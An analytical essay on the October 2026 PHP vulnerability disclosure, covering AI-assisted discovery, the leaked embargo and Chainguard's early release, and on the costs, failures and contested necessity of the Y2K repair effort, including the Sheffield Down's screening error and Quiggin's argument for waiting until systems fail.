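The October 2026 disclosure of two flaws in PHP shows how hard it can be to coordinate a repair in secret. The flaws could let an outsider take control of a web server without a password, and by some estimates more than 70% of websites run on PHP.

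A PHP developer noticed the first signs of one of the flaws in 2024 while fixing a different problem from an outside audit, according to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). Nobody had found a practical way to attack the flaw, and every proposed repair had a drawback, such as breaking existing programs or requiring changes to many third-party add-ons. The security team worked by consensus and could not agree on a repair. Work stopped and restarted for months, which the Foundation, a non-profit that pays some of PHP's developers, called "a structural failure".

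AI made the problem urgent. The security firm Calif began auditing PHP on 30 July 2026 under Patch the Planet, and on 11 August it reported a way to take control of a server. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault that day, and the security firm Wiz sent another report on 24 August. The Foundation's security staff then put the repair ahead of everything else and eventually worked through weekends. Since the start of July, PHP's security team had also published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce.

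PHP's maintainers led the repair, and a private coalition prepared for its release. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* statement of 21 October, companies including Wiz and Cloudflare helped prepare protections before the flaws were announced. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the coalition also brought in the White House, CISA and partners abroad. Companies that distribute PHP received the patch early under an embargo, an agreement to keep it private until a set time, so that their customers could update as soon as the flaws became public.

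### How the embargo broke

The Foundation says the plan worked well until two days before the intended release. At about 15:00 UTC on Tuesday 20 October, the catalogue numbers of the two flaws began to circulate online. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that a forum user who broke the news did not know about any restrictions.

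The Foundation brought the release forward by a day. It could not publish immediately because people were still packaging the fix for different systems. The advance notice gave a release time of 14:00 UTC on Wednesday and urged users to prepare, but did not describe the flaws. According to *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)* (Redmond, 2026), PHP's security team reserved the right to publish earlier if details leaked or attacks began.

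Calif then mistakenly published a video of its demonstration. It deleted the video, but copies spread. According to the Foundation, the video sped up other people's attempts to build an exploit (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). The Foundation watched several of these attempts on Tuesday evening and found none that worked.

Early on Wednesday, the software company Chainguard released repaired versions of PHP to its own users, more than six hours ahead of schedule, according to *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Chainguard, like other distributors, had received the patch in advance. The Foundation objected that attackers could now study the fix while "every other PHP user was still waiting for the release".

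Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, apologised for adding to the maintainers' stress but defended his decision, citing reports that attackers were already using the flaws. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that those reports are unconvincing and that Lorenc's decision was wrong. According to Mowshowitz, however, Amazon reported attacks from as early as 17 October. The Foundation could not find a working exploit on Tuesday, but that does not rule out attacks, since an attacker with an exploit would have no reason to post it.

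Even if attacks had begun, Lorenc's decision protected only people who used Chainguard's versions. The advance notice allowed for an earlier release to everyone if there was evidence of attacks, so he could have taken his evidence to the Foundation and pressed for one. The maintainers might have refused or not had the packages ready, but they could have weighed the risk to all PHP users.

Lorenc's account also shows how little secrecy the embargo could provide. On the Friday before the release, one of the original researchers told Chainguard that something was coming in PHP. Lorenc says his team found the same flaw that night with an advanced AI model and little more than an instruction to look for bad vulnerabilities. The software developer Anil Madhavapeddy had similarly argued, in an article covered by InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), that AI agents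 can turn public clues into working exploits, which makes embargoes less effective and faster patching more important.

### After the release

PHP's security team published the official fix at 13:40 UTC on Wednesday, 20 minutes ahead of schedule, according to EconoTimes' *PHP's Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026). Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day. Some sites, such as the discussion site 4chan, restricted their services before the patch was released. The Internet Archive detected attacks, went offline briefly, and used Anthropic's Claude to write fixes for its older versions of PHP.

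Nobody has shown how much of this disruption came from Chainguard's early release. The catalogue numbers and Calif's video were already public, and attackers could have studied the official patch anyway. The six lost hours mattered most to organisations that were ready to update at once, which could have avoided the danger if everyone had kept to the plan. They made little difference to a company that took three weeks to install the patch.

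Many sites could not install the patches, which covered only PHP 8.2 and later. Greig cites an analysis that found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, of which at least 758,000 (about 15%) used versions that no longer receive updates. Not all of these were necessarily vulnerable. The security group Cisco Talos estimated that roughly half of the vulnerable systems might never receive a patch.

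On 19 November, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported fixes for seven more critical flaws, including one that the October patch had not fully fixed.

Krazit (2026) writes in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that the process was in some ways a model of cooperation until it broke down at the last step. That description seems fair for the ten weeks after 11 August, when several competing companies helped a small team repair a central part of the web. It leaves out the previous two years, when the team knew about the underlying problem but lacked the people and the procedure to fix it.

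### How many people to tell

On the day of the release, OpenAI proposed a five-stage process for similar flaws. Maintainers and researchers first confirm the flaw, build a fix, and use AI models to look for ways around the fix. They then disclose the flaw to a few organisations that need time to prepare protections. Next, they bring in governments, and once the plans are settled, they tell more distributors and operators. After the release, they keep helping people install the patch.

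Under this plan, how early an organisation hears depends on how many others it protects, how long it needs to prepare, and whether it can keep a secret. The maintainers make the final decision, so they would have more say than they do over admission to a company's AI programme. Small operators would still tend to hear late because they protect few others, and they would depend on a hosting company or distributor that heard earlier.

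Telling more organisations prepares more of them but also makes a leak more likely. If each of 50 organisations independently has a 1% chance of leaking, the chance that at least one does is about 39%. With 200 organisations, it rises to about 87%. The real chances are unknown and vary between organisations, but a large group is hard to keep from leaking even if its members are careful. Y2K coordinators never faced this trade-off. When the UN meeting grew from about 120 countries to more than 170, the extra delegates made the work easier for everyone.

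OpenAI has asked maintainers and operators how to weigh early notice against the risk of a leak, how long the private period should last, and how to fix old versions that no longer get updates. It has also asked whether governments or operators should be allowed to use a vulnerability to patch systems they own or manage but can no longer log in to. It expects to need answers soon because it has already found several other significant vulnerabilities and thinks such discoveries will "increase sharply in the coming months".

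## What did Y2K cost, and what failed anyway?

Nobody kept complete records of what the Y2K effort cost or what failed despite it. The US Commerce Department put American spending at about $100 billion, and global estimates range from about $300 billion to $500 billion. Most reported failures were small and brief. The most harmful known case, a screening error at a hospital in Sheffield, England, went undetected for more than four months.

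### What the estimates counted

The Commerce Department published its figure on 17 November 1999, so part of it was a forecast. *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* (Brown and Campbell, 1999) drew on two other estimates. Federal Reserve analysts used listed companies' SEC filings. They put spending from 1998 to 2000 at $65 billion, including $15 billion by federal, state and local governments, and thought their method might understate company spending.

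The other estimate came from the research firm IDC, which surveyed 1,145 North American companies and 1,043 small businesses. It put the cost at $114 billion for 1995 to 2001, with a peak of $31.9 billion in 1998. IDC counted hardware, software, staff time and outside help, but not legal fees or the cost of dealing with chips in other equipment, such as factory machines.

The $100 billion figure is a rough estimate. Brown and Campbell were confident that the total would reach at least $50 billion and thought it unlikely to exceed $150 billion. The estimate also allowed for repairing unexpected breakdowns after the new year, according to Government Executive's *Y2K costs government, businesses $100 billion* (1999).

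The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem listed several higher estimates in its final report but did not explain what Gartner or a *Newsweek* journalist had counted in theirs.

| Estimate by | What it covered | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve analysts | US, 1998–2000 | $65 billion |
| Commerce Department | US, 1995–2001 | about $100 billion |
| IDC, October 1999 | US, computer-related spending, 1995–2001 | $114 billion |
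| IDC, later | US | $134 billion |
| Gartner | US | $150–225 billion |
| IDC, later | Worldwide | $308 billion or $320 billion, depending on the account |
| *Newsweek* journalist | Worldwide | $500 billion |

IDC's $134 billion apparently covers only preparation, because a later account adds $13 billion for fixing problems in 2000 and 2001. IDC's October estimate for the years up to 1999 was about $108 billion. If the $108 billion and $134 billion figures cover the same work, IDC raised its estimate by about a quarter.

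Many organisations estimated their costs by the line of code, often at one dollar to check, repair and test each line. The railway company Union Pacific had 12 million lines in 7,000 programs, and expected to need 200,000 hours to convert them. At a dollar a line, the work would cost $12 million, or $60 an hour, which is a plausible rate for a programmer. But the rule covers only software, so it leaves out the cost of new machines and of checking pumps and lifts.

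### How the federal estimate grew

The federal government's costs are better documented, although agencies badly underestimated them at first. GAO tracked the combined estimate of the 24 main departments and agencies, which rose from $2.3 billion in February 1997 to $3.9 billion that November, $7.2 billion in November 1998 and $8.7 billion in May 1999. The Department of Defense accounted for about $2.7 billion of the increase. The Department of Health and Human Services' estimate rose twelvefold, from $91 million to $1.1 billion.

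The first estimates were low partly because many agencies made them before they had finished assessing their systems. The emergency money Congress approved in October 1998 may also have raised the later estimates, since agencies planned to spend some of it on new personal computers and network equipment.

Even the later federal figures are uncertain. Nine of the 24 agencies told GAO that from 1996 to 1998 they had not tracked their actual Y2K costs separately. The Department of the Interior said it had never been required to. From August 1998 on, OMB's totals were $700 million to $900 million lower than the sum of the agencies' own reports. OMB excluded some spending that it did not consider Y2K work, including $92 million at the Treasury that came from the emergency Y2K fund, but did not explain the whole gap. Its final figure for federal Y2K spending was $8.34 billion.

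### Upgrades that were coming anyway

Organisations that replaced old systems because of Y2K would often have replaced them within a few years anyway. Brown and Campbell called this "shifting forward" investment, and warned that Y2K spending was often hard to separate from normal maintenance and upgrades.

Suppose a company planned to spend $1 million on new computers in 2001 but bought them in 1999 because the old ones could not handle dates after 1999. Its accounts might show $1 million of Y2K spending, but at 6% interest, paying two years early costs only about $120,000. The company also gets better machines two years earlier, although it will probably have to replace them sooner.

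Buying early can still badly hurt a company that is short of cash. Lamonts Apparel, which ran 38 department stores in the Pacific Northwest, spent $10 million on new cash registers and other hardware as part of its Y2K work. It then filed for bankruptcy protection, blaming slow sales and unexpected Y2K costs.

The estimates also miss some costs, such as the projects that organisations postponed. GAO reported that federal agencies had put off many technology projects to free staff for Y2K, and that demand for system improvements and computer security had grown meanwhile. Late in 1999, many companies stopped installing new systems to avoid disturbing the ones they had tested, and IBM's sales of complex systems slowed. The extra cost of Y2K could still be well below $100 billion if early upgrades made up a large share of the total, but nobody measured that share.

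### Wrong dates and delayed payments

Y2K failures began well before the new year. In November 1999, Brown and Campbell cited surveys suggesting that most firms had already had failures and had usually fixed them quickly.

On 28 December 1999, about 10,000 card machines that the bank HSBC had supplied to British shops stopped processing payments, and the shops had to use paper slips. The machines checked four working days ahead to make sure that each payment would go through in time. From 28 December, that period extended into January 2000, which the machines read as January 1900. They recovered on 1 January without a repair, presumably because both dates in the calculation now fell in "00". Willemssen, citing the British government's Y2K centre, gives a slightly different account, in which the fault affected about 5% of bank-supplied terminals and was largely resolved by the morning of 30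 December.

Many of the failures on 1 January only put a wrong date on a screen or a document. The US Naval Observatory, which keeps the country's official time, showed the year on its website as 19100. This typically happens when a program counts the years since 1900 and puts "19" in front of the result, which works until the count reaches 100. Korea University issued graduation certificates dated 1900. A video shop in New York charged a customer $91,250 because its computer recorded a tape as 100 years late.

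The most widespread failure in Willemssen's review was in credit card processing. More than 7,000 small shops and mail-order firms had not upgraded their software, and it charged customers repeatedly for the same purchases. By 6 January, card companies had found over 470,000 duplicate charges. The software's maker said it had told users in February 1999 that they would need the upgrade, which was free. The card companies refused to settle payments for these merchants until they installed the upgrade, and by 19 January more than 5,800 had fixed their systems.

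Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, had trouble because of its partners' computers. A bank that handled payments for six of its contractors could not receive their transactions electronically, so the contractors sent diskettes by overnight mail until the bank fixed its software on 6 January. The problem delayed at least $50 million in payments to hospitals and nursing homes by a day. Another contractor received about 11,000 claims dated 1900 or 2099, mostly from providers that had not upgraded.

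Failures like these were often tiny compared with the work that continued normally. On 3 January, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago processed about $5 billion in tax payments but failed to transfer about $700,000, which it transferred the next day.

### Failures in safety systems

A few faults affected safety-related equipment. At eight US airports, including Chicago, Denver and New York's LaGuardia, a system that warns of sudden changes in wind stopped working at midnight Greenwich Mean Time. Staff took between five minutes and just over two hours to restart it. The FAA had no backup for the system, so Willemssen thought the failure could have affected flights in severe weather.

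The police of the Navajo Nation, a Native American territory in the southwestern US, lost seven of their eight dispatch servers. They worked by hand until technicians repaired all the servers on 19 January. Near Seoul, 902 heating systems in an apartment building failed at midnight, and residents waited 19 hours for normal heating. Hospitals in several countries found faults in heart monitors, dialysis machines and blood analysers, but none reported harm to patients at the time.

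These failures did little damage partly because people noticed them immediately and could restart the equipment or work without it. The fault in Sheffield lasted much longer because the computer seemed to be working.

### The Sheffield screening error

A laboratory at Sheffield's Northern General Hospital estimated each pregnant woman's risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Its software started with the risk for a woman her age, which rises as women get older, and adjusted it using blood test results. Most screening centres offered a more definitive test, amniocentesis, to women whose risk was above a cutoff between 1 in 200 and 1 in 300. Amniocentesis causes a miscarriage in about 1 in 200 cases, so doctors did not offer it to everyone.

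From 4 January 2000, a Y2K fault caused Down's syndrome screening software to miscalculate mothers' ages. According to The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening*, about 4,000 women at nine hospitals took the test before staff discovered the error on 24 May. The laboratory told about 150 of them that they were at low risk when they were at high risk. Liability Risk and Insurance's *Down's syndrome risks* describes one woman whose risk the laboratory put at 1 in 1,320 in February and later revised to 1 in 80.

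Chozos's *Error handling in NHS screening programmes* uses the official inquiry to trace how the laboratory missed repeated warnings. Laboratory staff had written the software in 1988, and one of them had tested it for Y2K shortly before the new year. In mid-January, a senior nurse at another hospital noticed that too few women were getting high-risk results. She then saw a low-risk result for an older woman whose age alone should have made her high risk. When the nurse reported this, the person who had done the Y2K test assured a colleague that everything was fine, and the laboratory did not record the complaint.

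A midwife at a third hospital noticed the same pattern in the spring, telephoned several times, and put her concerns in writing in May. Around the same time, antenatal staff asked the laboratory to correct two women's dates of birth. A technician entered the new dates and saw that the calculated risk did not change, which made the fault hard to deny. When one of the program's developers finally examined it, he found and corrected the error in 37 minutes.

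Because of the delay, the women learned of their risk much later in pregnancy, when they had less time to decide about further tests. Two had late abortions. The Independent reported that four others gave birth to babies with Down's syndrome, but Chozos reports two. Sources also differ on the number of wrong results, from about 150 to Chozos's 158. The usual figure of 154 comes from early press coverage, such as The Independent's *Down's test anguish for 154 women after error*.

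The inquiry blamed overconfidence. The screening service had worked well for years, so when the results looked odd, staff assumed that the mix of patients had changed. The Y2K test made this worse by giving staff a reason to dismiss the nurse's evidence.

### Leap day and the start of 2001

Some programs ran correctly on 1 January 2000 but failed on 29 February. A year divisible by 100 is normally not a leap year, but one divisible by 400 is. A program that implemented only the first part of this rule treated 1 March as the day after 28 February.

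About 4,000 payment terminals in New Zealand could not verify transactions properly that day. At Reagan National Airport near Washington, the kerbside baggage program did not recognise the date, and passengers had long delays. Montreal's tax system miscalculated interest on late payments, and the city had to shut it down for repairs the day before taxes were due.

The same mistake could cause failures again on 31 December 2000, the 366th day of the year. All 29 of Norway's new Signatur trains would not start that day because their computers did not accept the date. Engineers got them running by setting the clocks back a month. The next day, many cash registers at 7-Eleven shops stopped accepting cards because they read 2001 as 1901, although they had worked throughout 2000. In South Africa, First National Bank made the same error on about 16,000 transactions and charged some customers the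 wrong interest. Both companies fixed the problem within days.

### Why the record is incomplete

A company that found a fault on Saturday 1 January and fixed it before customers returned on Monday had nothing to gain by announcing it. The Senate committee knew of hundreds of problems but thought the full extent would probably never be known. Koskinen said on 3 January that some private companies were probably having minor problems and not reporting them.

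Governments abroad had the same reasons to stay quiet. Britain was one of the 32 countries that reported no incidents on the International Y2K Cooperation Center's website. Yet the Senate committee's list for Britain includes faults in monitoring systems at two nuclear power stations, and surveys in which about 5% of private firms had computer failures. According to Deseret News, Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the committee, blamed embarrassment and said some people had later denied real problems. Some of the 32 countries may have been honest, however, because the website focused on problems that reduced a service.

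The surveys suggest that the lists left out many failures. In a country with a million firms, a 5% failure rate would mean 50,000 firms with at least one failure, far more than the hundreds of incidents the committee knew of worldwide. The committee gives a rate of more than 15% for small businesses in France. It does not explain the survey methods, so the rates are only rough.

The lists also include events that may have had nothing to do with dates. The committee could not check the reports itself. Its examples include a 30-minute power cut in Carson City, Nevada, with no stated cause. Federal officials investigated an online report of a faulty hospital dispensing system and found that the report was false.

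The main official reviews also came too early to include faults that took months to find. Willemssen testified to Congress on 27 January 2000, and the Senate committee published its final report on 29 February. The Sheffield laboratory was still sending out wrong results on both dates.

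## Did the Y2K spending prevent serious harm?

Some of the Y2K spending clearly prevented harm. Before 2000, engineers found and repaired faults that would have disabled a British anti-aircraft missile and made shops' card machines reject valid cards. It is much less clear whether the whole effort was worth its cost. Countries and small firms that did far less to prepare got through the new year about as well as large American companies, and nobody has measured the reasons.

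### Faults found in advance

An organisation could find out what a date fault would do by setting a system's clock forward. When Chrysler tried this at a car plant in mid-1997, the security system shut down and would not let anyone in or out. The time clocks also failed, so the company could not have calculated people's pay. A Swedish nuclear power company ran the same test in mid-1998, expecting no trouble, but the reactor's computers did not recognise the date and shut the reactor down.

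*What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) collects these and other cases. Martyn Thomas ran Y2K services internationally for the consultancy Deloitte & Touche and later audited the Y2K programme of Britain's air traffic control service. He reports that the Ministry of Defence found a fault in the field equipment that activates the Rapier anti-aircraft missile, and that the fault would have left the missile unable to respond to an attack. About 10% of the machines that read Visa cards could not handle cards that expired after 1999, so Visa asked its banks to stop issuing such cards for a while and later prepared to fine banks that had not fixed the problem.

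The food company Kraft tested 832 of the small computers that control its production lines. Only 83 used dates, and about three of those had faults, so over 99% of the controllers would have worked if nobody had checked them. But even one faulty controller could stop a line, because Kraft has to destroy food when it cannot be sure it was cooked properly.

Some of these cases have better sources than others. Chrysler's chairman described the plant test himself, but Thomas heard about a serious fault on BP's oil platforms from his consultants, who had found it. They told him that BP thought this one discovery justified its whole Y2K programme. Tests also show only that a system fails, not how long people would need to restore it or work around it, for example by propping open a jammed door.

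A failure in a large financial system is much harder to work around. In his interview with the Office of International Information Programs, John Koskinen said that if everyone had stopped work at the start of 1998, the New York Stock Exchange could not have opened on 3 January 2000. Los Angeles County estimated that about 60% of its systems would have stopped, leaving it unable to pay its staff or residents' benefits. Nobody can check these claims now, but they are plausible. The major banks needed several years to repair their millions of lines of code, so a bank that waited for its software to fail could not have caught up in a weekend.

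The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem concluded that the effort was justified and the spending necessary. It relied on testimony and research from 1998 and early 1999, which had persuaded it that the consequences of doing less were too dire to risk. The committee was surprised by the low number of failures abroad, though not by the good result in the United States.

### Quiggin's case for waiting

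John Quiggin, an economist at the University of Queensland, was one of the few people who argued in print before 2000 that the threat was exaggerated. In *The Y2K scare* (2005), he argues that most of the money spent specifically on Y2K was wasted. He would have repaired the few systems that had to run without interruption, such as an aeroplane's navigation computer, and fixed nearly everything else only if it failed.

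His main evidence is that countries and organisations that did little to prepare had little trouble. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated later that year that only 15% of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. According to Quiggin, countries in Eastern Europe almost entirely ignored the problem. In November 1999 Taskforce 2000, a British business body, advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. None of these countries had serious failures. Schools and small firms that had done nothing also reopened in January with few problems.

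The President's Council suggested that small firms had fixed their faults quickly without reporting them. Quiggin reads this as an admission that fix on failure, or repairing systems only after they failed, worked for most of America's 23 million small businesses. But some of their customers were charged more than once for the same purchase because merchants had skipped a free software upgrade.

Quiggin also thinks officials could have seen by mid-1999 that the threat was small. Gartner had forecast that 35% of Y2K failures would happen during 1999. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year in 1999, so their accounting systems had to handle 2000 dates early. Nobody reported a failure in a critical system, and Quiggin concluded that such systems would keep working in 2000 even without more repairs. This is a good argument against some of the spending in late 1999. But most large organisations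 had been repairing their systems for years by then, so the lack of reported critical failures does not show that the earlier work was unnecessary.

He also argues, less convincingly, that date errors in earlier leap years were probably minor, because there must have been many and nobody publicised any serious ones. Thomas gives a counterexample from an aluminium plant, whose control software calculated the date by subtracting the number of days already counted from 366. On 31 December 1996, the 366th day of the year, the answer was zero, and the program could handle only positive numbers. The whole system shut down, which damaged equipment and delayed production for a long time. A sister plant in Tasmania ran the same software, but its staff heard about the fault in time and took manual control to prevent a shutdown.

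Quiggin attributes the overspending to how organisations assign blame. A manager who argued for fixing systems only after they failed would get little credit for saving money, but would be blamed if anything broke. A manager who paid to check everything ran almost no risk, because a quiet new year would look like proof of success. Fear of lawsuits made this worse, especially in English-speaking countries, and he thinks this partly explains why the alarm was concentrated there. Koskinen, who defended the spending, described the same pressure when he said that no company head could have responded to a major failure with "Look how much money I saved by not fixing it right."

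Companies' willingness to pay is therefore weak evidence that the spending was necessary. According to Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000), Representative Stephen Horn argued that federal agencies had spent their money well because private companies had spent heavily too, and that boards would not have let a listed company squander hundreds of millions of dollars. But directors who feared blame or a lawsuit might have approved the money anyway. Quiggin's explanation is similarly limited, because a manager who fears blame may still be paying for a repair that the company needs.

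### Two judgements from before the rollover

Two sceptical judgements from 1999 are useful because they were made before people on either side could fit their arguments to the outcome.

In *The Millennium Bug*, Anderson (1999) reported on a survey of systems at the University of Cambridge three weeks before the new year. The university had about 7,000 staff in more than a hundred departments, institutes and colleges. Some treated patients or ran particle accelerators, and the colleges worked much like hotels, so Anderson thought they resembled a broad sample of small and medium-sized businesses.

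Most of the university's systems had no problem, and most of the faulty ones were personal computers that needed only a date reset after the new year. Other equipment would produce wrong dates that did not matter, such as a heart monitor whose recordings doctors interpreted immediately. The university did replace some equipment, including several radiation counters, two door-access systems and three intruder alarms. But Anderson concluded that none of the faults found so far would have seriously affected the university if it had ignored them until January. If an electronic lock failed, someone could fit an ordinary metal one in half an hour. His own laboratory issued only 200 to 300 cheques a month, so it could have gone back to writing them by hand.

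The survey changed Anderson's mind. In July 1998 he had put the chance of serious national disruption at about 5% and of lesser but significant disruption at about 15%. He gave a 60% chance to indirect disruption from business failures overseas, and only 20% to no measurable damage. By December 1999 he thought the average small business owner was acting rationally by doing nothing. He still worried about big companies and banks, because their central systems could take years to change and some might have no workaround.

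His result also depended on manufacturers, who had supplied patches for all the major equipment that needed them, such as the university's scanners. Anderson thought that customers would otherwise have sued. The survey therefore shows how little Cambridge gained from its own checking once its suppliers had repaired their products, but not what would have happened if the suppliers had also done nothing.

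The Australian Treasury was the other sceptic. In March 1999, according to The Canberra Times, the Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade warned the cabinet that up to half of the world's governments and companies could have at least one mission-critical failure. The department said the total cost could reach $3.2 trillion, and that almost 40% of Australia's trade was with countries at high or extreme risk, including Japan, Germany and China.

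The Treasury called this "overly pessimistic". It expected a small effect on the economy and was puzzled that anyone had rated Germany and Japan as high-risk. It pointed out that firms knew exactly when the trouble would come, so they could arrange other ways to keep producing until they had fixed the problem. It thought the greatest immediate threat was a loss of confidence among businesses and consumers.

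The Treasury correctly forecast a small economic effect, but it made that forecast while repairs were under way. If those repairs were going well, it should have expected a small effect. Its advice is good evidence that a careful reader could reject the worst forecasts nine months before the deadline, but not that companies could have stopped the repairs.

### Why did the less prepared countries have so little trouble?

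Before the rollover, Anderson noticed that British companies such as BT and Unilever were spending nine-figure sums on Y2K, while their counterparts in Korea and the Czech Republic were doing nothing. Both groups used similar equipment, so he concluded that they "could not both be right". Defenders of the spending have offered several explanations for why countries that did less avoided serious trouble.

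Thomas quotes International Y2K Cooperation Center figures for 1999, when the United States spent about $34 billion on Y2K and Italy about $2.5 billion. That is a ratio of nearly 14 to 1, but the United States also had far more equipment to repair. Per telephone line, a rough measure of how many digital systems a country had, the United States spent about $195 and Italy $97. Italy was spending about half as much for its size, although the true gap was probably larger because American organisations had done much of their work before 1999. The Center put Bulgaria's figure at only $2 per line, so hidden spending cannot explain why Eastern Europe had so little trouble.

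The Senate committee thought that outsiders had underestimated how much countries repaired in the last two months of 1999. There is some evidence that companies could catch up late. *Reflection on Y2K* (Young) drew on surveys of people involved and found that even companies that started late usually met the deadline. By 1999 they had better tools and could use other people's test results. The claim that whole countries caught up is mostly conjecture. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin 2004), an earlier version of Quiggin's article, says that Eastern European countries made little or no extra effort in the second half of 1999, but it does not give measurements either.

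The Senate committee reported that many countries and organisations set their computers' clocks back to an earlier year. The year 1972, for instance, has the same weekdays and leap day as 2000. This works for equipment that doesn't exchange dates with other systems, and Anderson found devices at Cambridge that ran normally with their clocks set back. The committee said most fixes outside the United States were of this kind, but it did not say how it knew. If the committee was right, this explanation supports Quiggin's case as much as it weakens it, because resetting a clock costs far less than rewriting a program.

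There is good evidence, especially from Italy, that multinational companies helped fix Y2K problems. *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* (Umpleby, 2017) describes a conference of Y2K managers in January 2000. Italy did not appoint a national coordinator until late 1998, and he had no office, staff or budget for several months. When he began to check with the main utilities, they told him, "It's been fixed." Multinational companies had apparently been working with the utilities without telling the government.

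Shell also ran seminars and technical training for its suppliers. Motorola helped its Asian suppliers find faults, and paid overtime to support paging and radio networks in Italy over the new year, according to *Computer Experts Try to Explain Why Y2K Bug's Bite Wasn't Worse*, a press report from January 2000. There was evidence of readiness abroad before the new year, so this explanation was not just an excuse invented afterwards. Umpleby says that American embassies asked multinationals about local utilities in autumn 1999 and learned that the utilities were in good shape. By November the US government expected very few significant disruptions abroad and decided against a general evacuation of Americans.

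**Manual fallback.** Umpleby also reports that fossil-fuel power plants in Russia and Ukraine had faults in their automatic systems, so staff ran them by hand. American and European organisations helped repair other essential equipment there. Low demand may have helped elsewhere. According to one report at the conference, electricity use on New Year's Eve was a third of normal, so when some equipment failed, other plants could supply the power. These cases show that fallback worked in some places. They support having staff ready to take over, which is close to what Quiggin recommended, but provide little evidence about the value of expensive repairs.

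**Fixes in routine updates.** A few days after the rollover, Rankin (2000) argued in *Y2K* that countries were not independent tests of whether the spending was needed, because American companies designed most of the world's hardware and software, and a repair made in the United States could protect users everywhere. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* makes the same argument, but neither article measures how many unprepared organisations received such fixes.

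Koskinen said that many technology companies had supplied free patches. Umpleby notes that only six to eight manufacturers made the control systems that caused the most concern in power networks, water supplies and gas pipelines, so one manufacturer's fix could reach many countries. But customers still had to install the fixes, and an organisation that ignored Y2K might have ignored the patches too. Software makers also could not repair programs that a bank or ministry had written for itself. Suppliers' fixes may explain much or very little of the absence of serious failures.

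Some countries may have had little trouble because they depended less on computers. Koskinen said that many power and telephone systems in developing countries used analogue controls, and so had little that could misread a date. John Hamre, the US deputy defense secretary, admitted that Pentagon analysts may have wrongly assumed that the rest of the world had American business practices. The explanation is convincing for the poorest countries, but Quiggin calls it "absurd" for Italy, where computers were everywhere. He adds that less advanced countries should have had more trouble if they relied on old mainframe programs, which were the most likely to have the fault. The Senate committee conceded that little was known about how far other countries had automated their infrastructure, so neither side could support its view with figures.

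The reports that little went wrong were also limited in what they covered. Willemssen told Congress that American embassies had mainly reported whether services such as electricity and telephones were working for them as users. Those reports would have missed problems such as a payroll error at an Italian company. Rankin says that The Gambia did have major problems on the night of the date change. He thought this one example was enough to prove that the fault could do harm, but one small country's experience is weak evidence of what would have happened in others.

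These explanations work better for utilities and large companies than for small firms and schools. Multinationals had no reason to send engineers to village schools, and few small firms would have followed the technical advice. The faults in their systems were probably easy to fix or live with, as Anderson had found at Cambridge.

### What a quiet new year can prove

According to Quiggin's earlier version, 63% of the 1,750 technology professionals and consumers in one survey in 2000 thought that Y2K had been mostly hype. The quiet new year doesn't show whether they were right, because little would have broken on 1 January whether the repairs had worked or the threat had been small all along.

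Anthony Finkelstein, a professor of software engineering, made the opposite complaint in the BBC's *How the UK coped with the millennium bug 15 years ago*. He compared defenders of the spending to someone who sells tiger repellent in a London suburb and boasts that no customer has been hurt. He also said that nobody had measured how often systems failed in an ordinary week, so nobody could tell how many failures Y2K had added. The tiger comparison is unfair in one respect, because engineers had found plenty of date faults, while London has no wild tigers.

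A calculation with assumed numbers shows how much each piece of evidence should count. Suppose someone initially sees a 50% chance that unrepaired systems would have failed seriously. If they would have, the United States still had, say, an 80% chance of a quiet rollover, because it had made most of the repairs. If they would not have, the chance of a quiet rollover was, say, 95%.

Of 1,000 imagined worlds, 500 face a serious threat, and 400 of those have a quiet rollover in the United States. The other 500 face a minor threat, and 475 of those have a quiet rollover. Of the 875 quiet worlds, 400 (about 46%) faced a serious threat. A quiet American rollover therefore lowers the probability of a serious threat only from 50% to about 46%, so it is very weak evidence about whether the repairs were needed.

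The absence of serious trouble in the less prepared countries can be much stronger evidence about the size of the threat. Suppose these countries also had a 95% chance of avoiding serious trouble if the threat was minor. The strength of the evidence then depends on how likely they were to avoid it if the threat was serious.

| Chance that less prepared countries stay quiet if the threat was serious | Belief in a serious threat afterwards |
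|---|---|
| 20% | 15% |
| 60% | 35% |
| 90% | 44% |

In the first row, for example, 20% of the 400 serious worlds is 80, and 95% of the 475 minor ones is about 451. Serious worlds are then 80 of the remaining 531, or 15%.

Much of the dispute depends on that number, which nobody measured. Someone who thinks Italy and Eastern Europe did almost nothing will choose a figure near 20% and largely agree with Quiggin, while someone who thinks multinationals, clock changes and imported fixes protected those countries will choose 60% or more and can reasonably remain unsure. Narrowing the range would require records of which systems each country had repaired and how the unrepaired ones behaved.

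The final belief also depends on the starting belief. A person who began at 80%, perhaps after seeing the results of Chrysler's test, would end at 41% in the first row and 68% in the second.

The calculation also treats the less prepared countries as a single piece of evidence. If three countries each had a 60% chance of staying quiet under a serious threat, and their results were independent, belief would fall to about 18% instead of 35%. But Rankin argues that the same American fixes reached many countries, so their results were not independent. Counting each quiet country as a separate test would exaggerate the case against the repairs.

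### Necessary, justified or efficient?

People who argue about whether the Y2K spending was worth it are often asking different questions: whether some repairs were necessary, whether the whole sum was justified by what people knew at the time, or whether organisations spent it efficiently. Some repairs could have been necessary even if the whole sum wasn't justified, and the sum could have been justified even if organisations spent it inefficiently.

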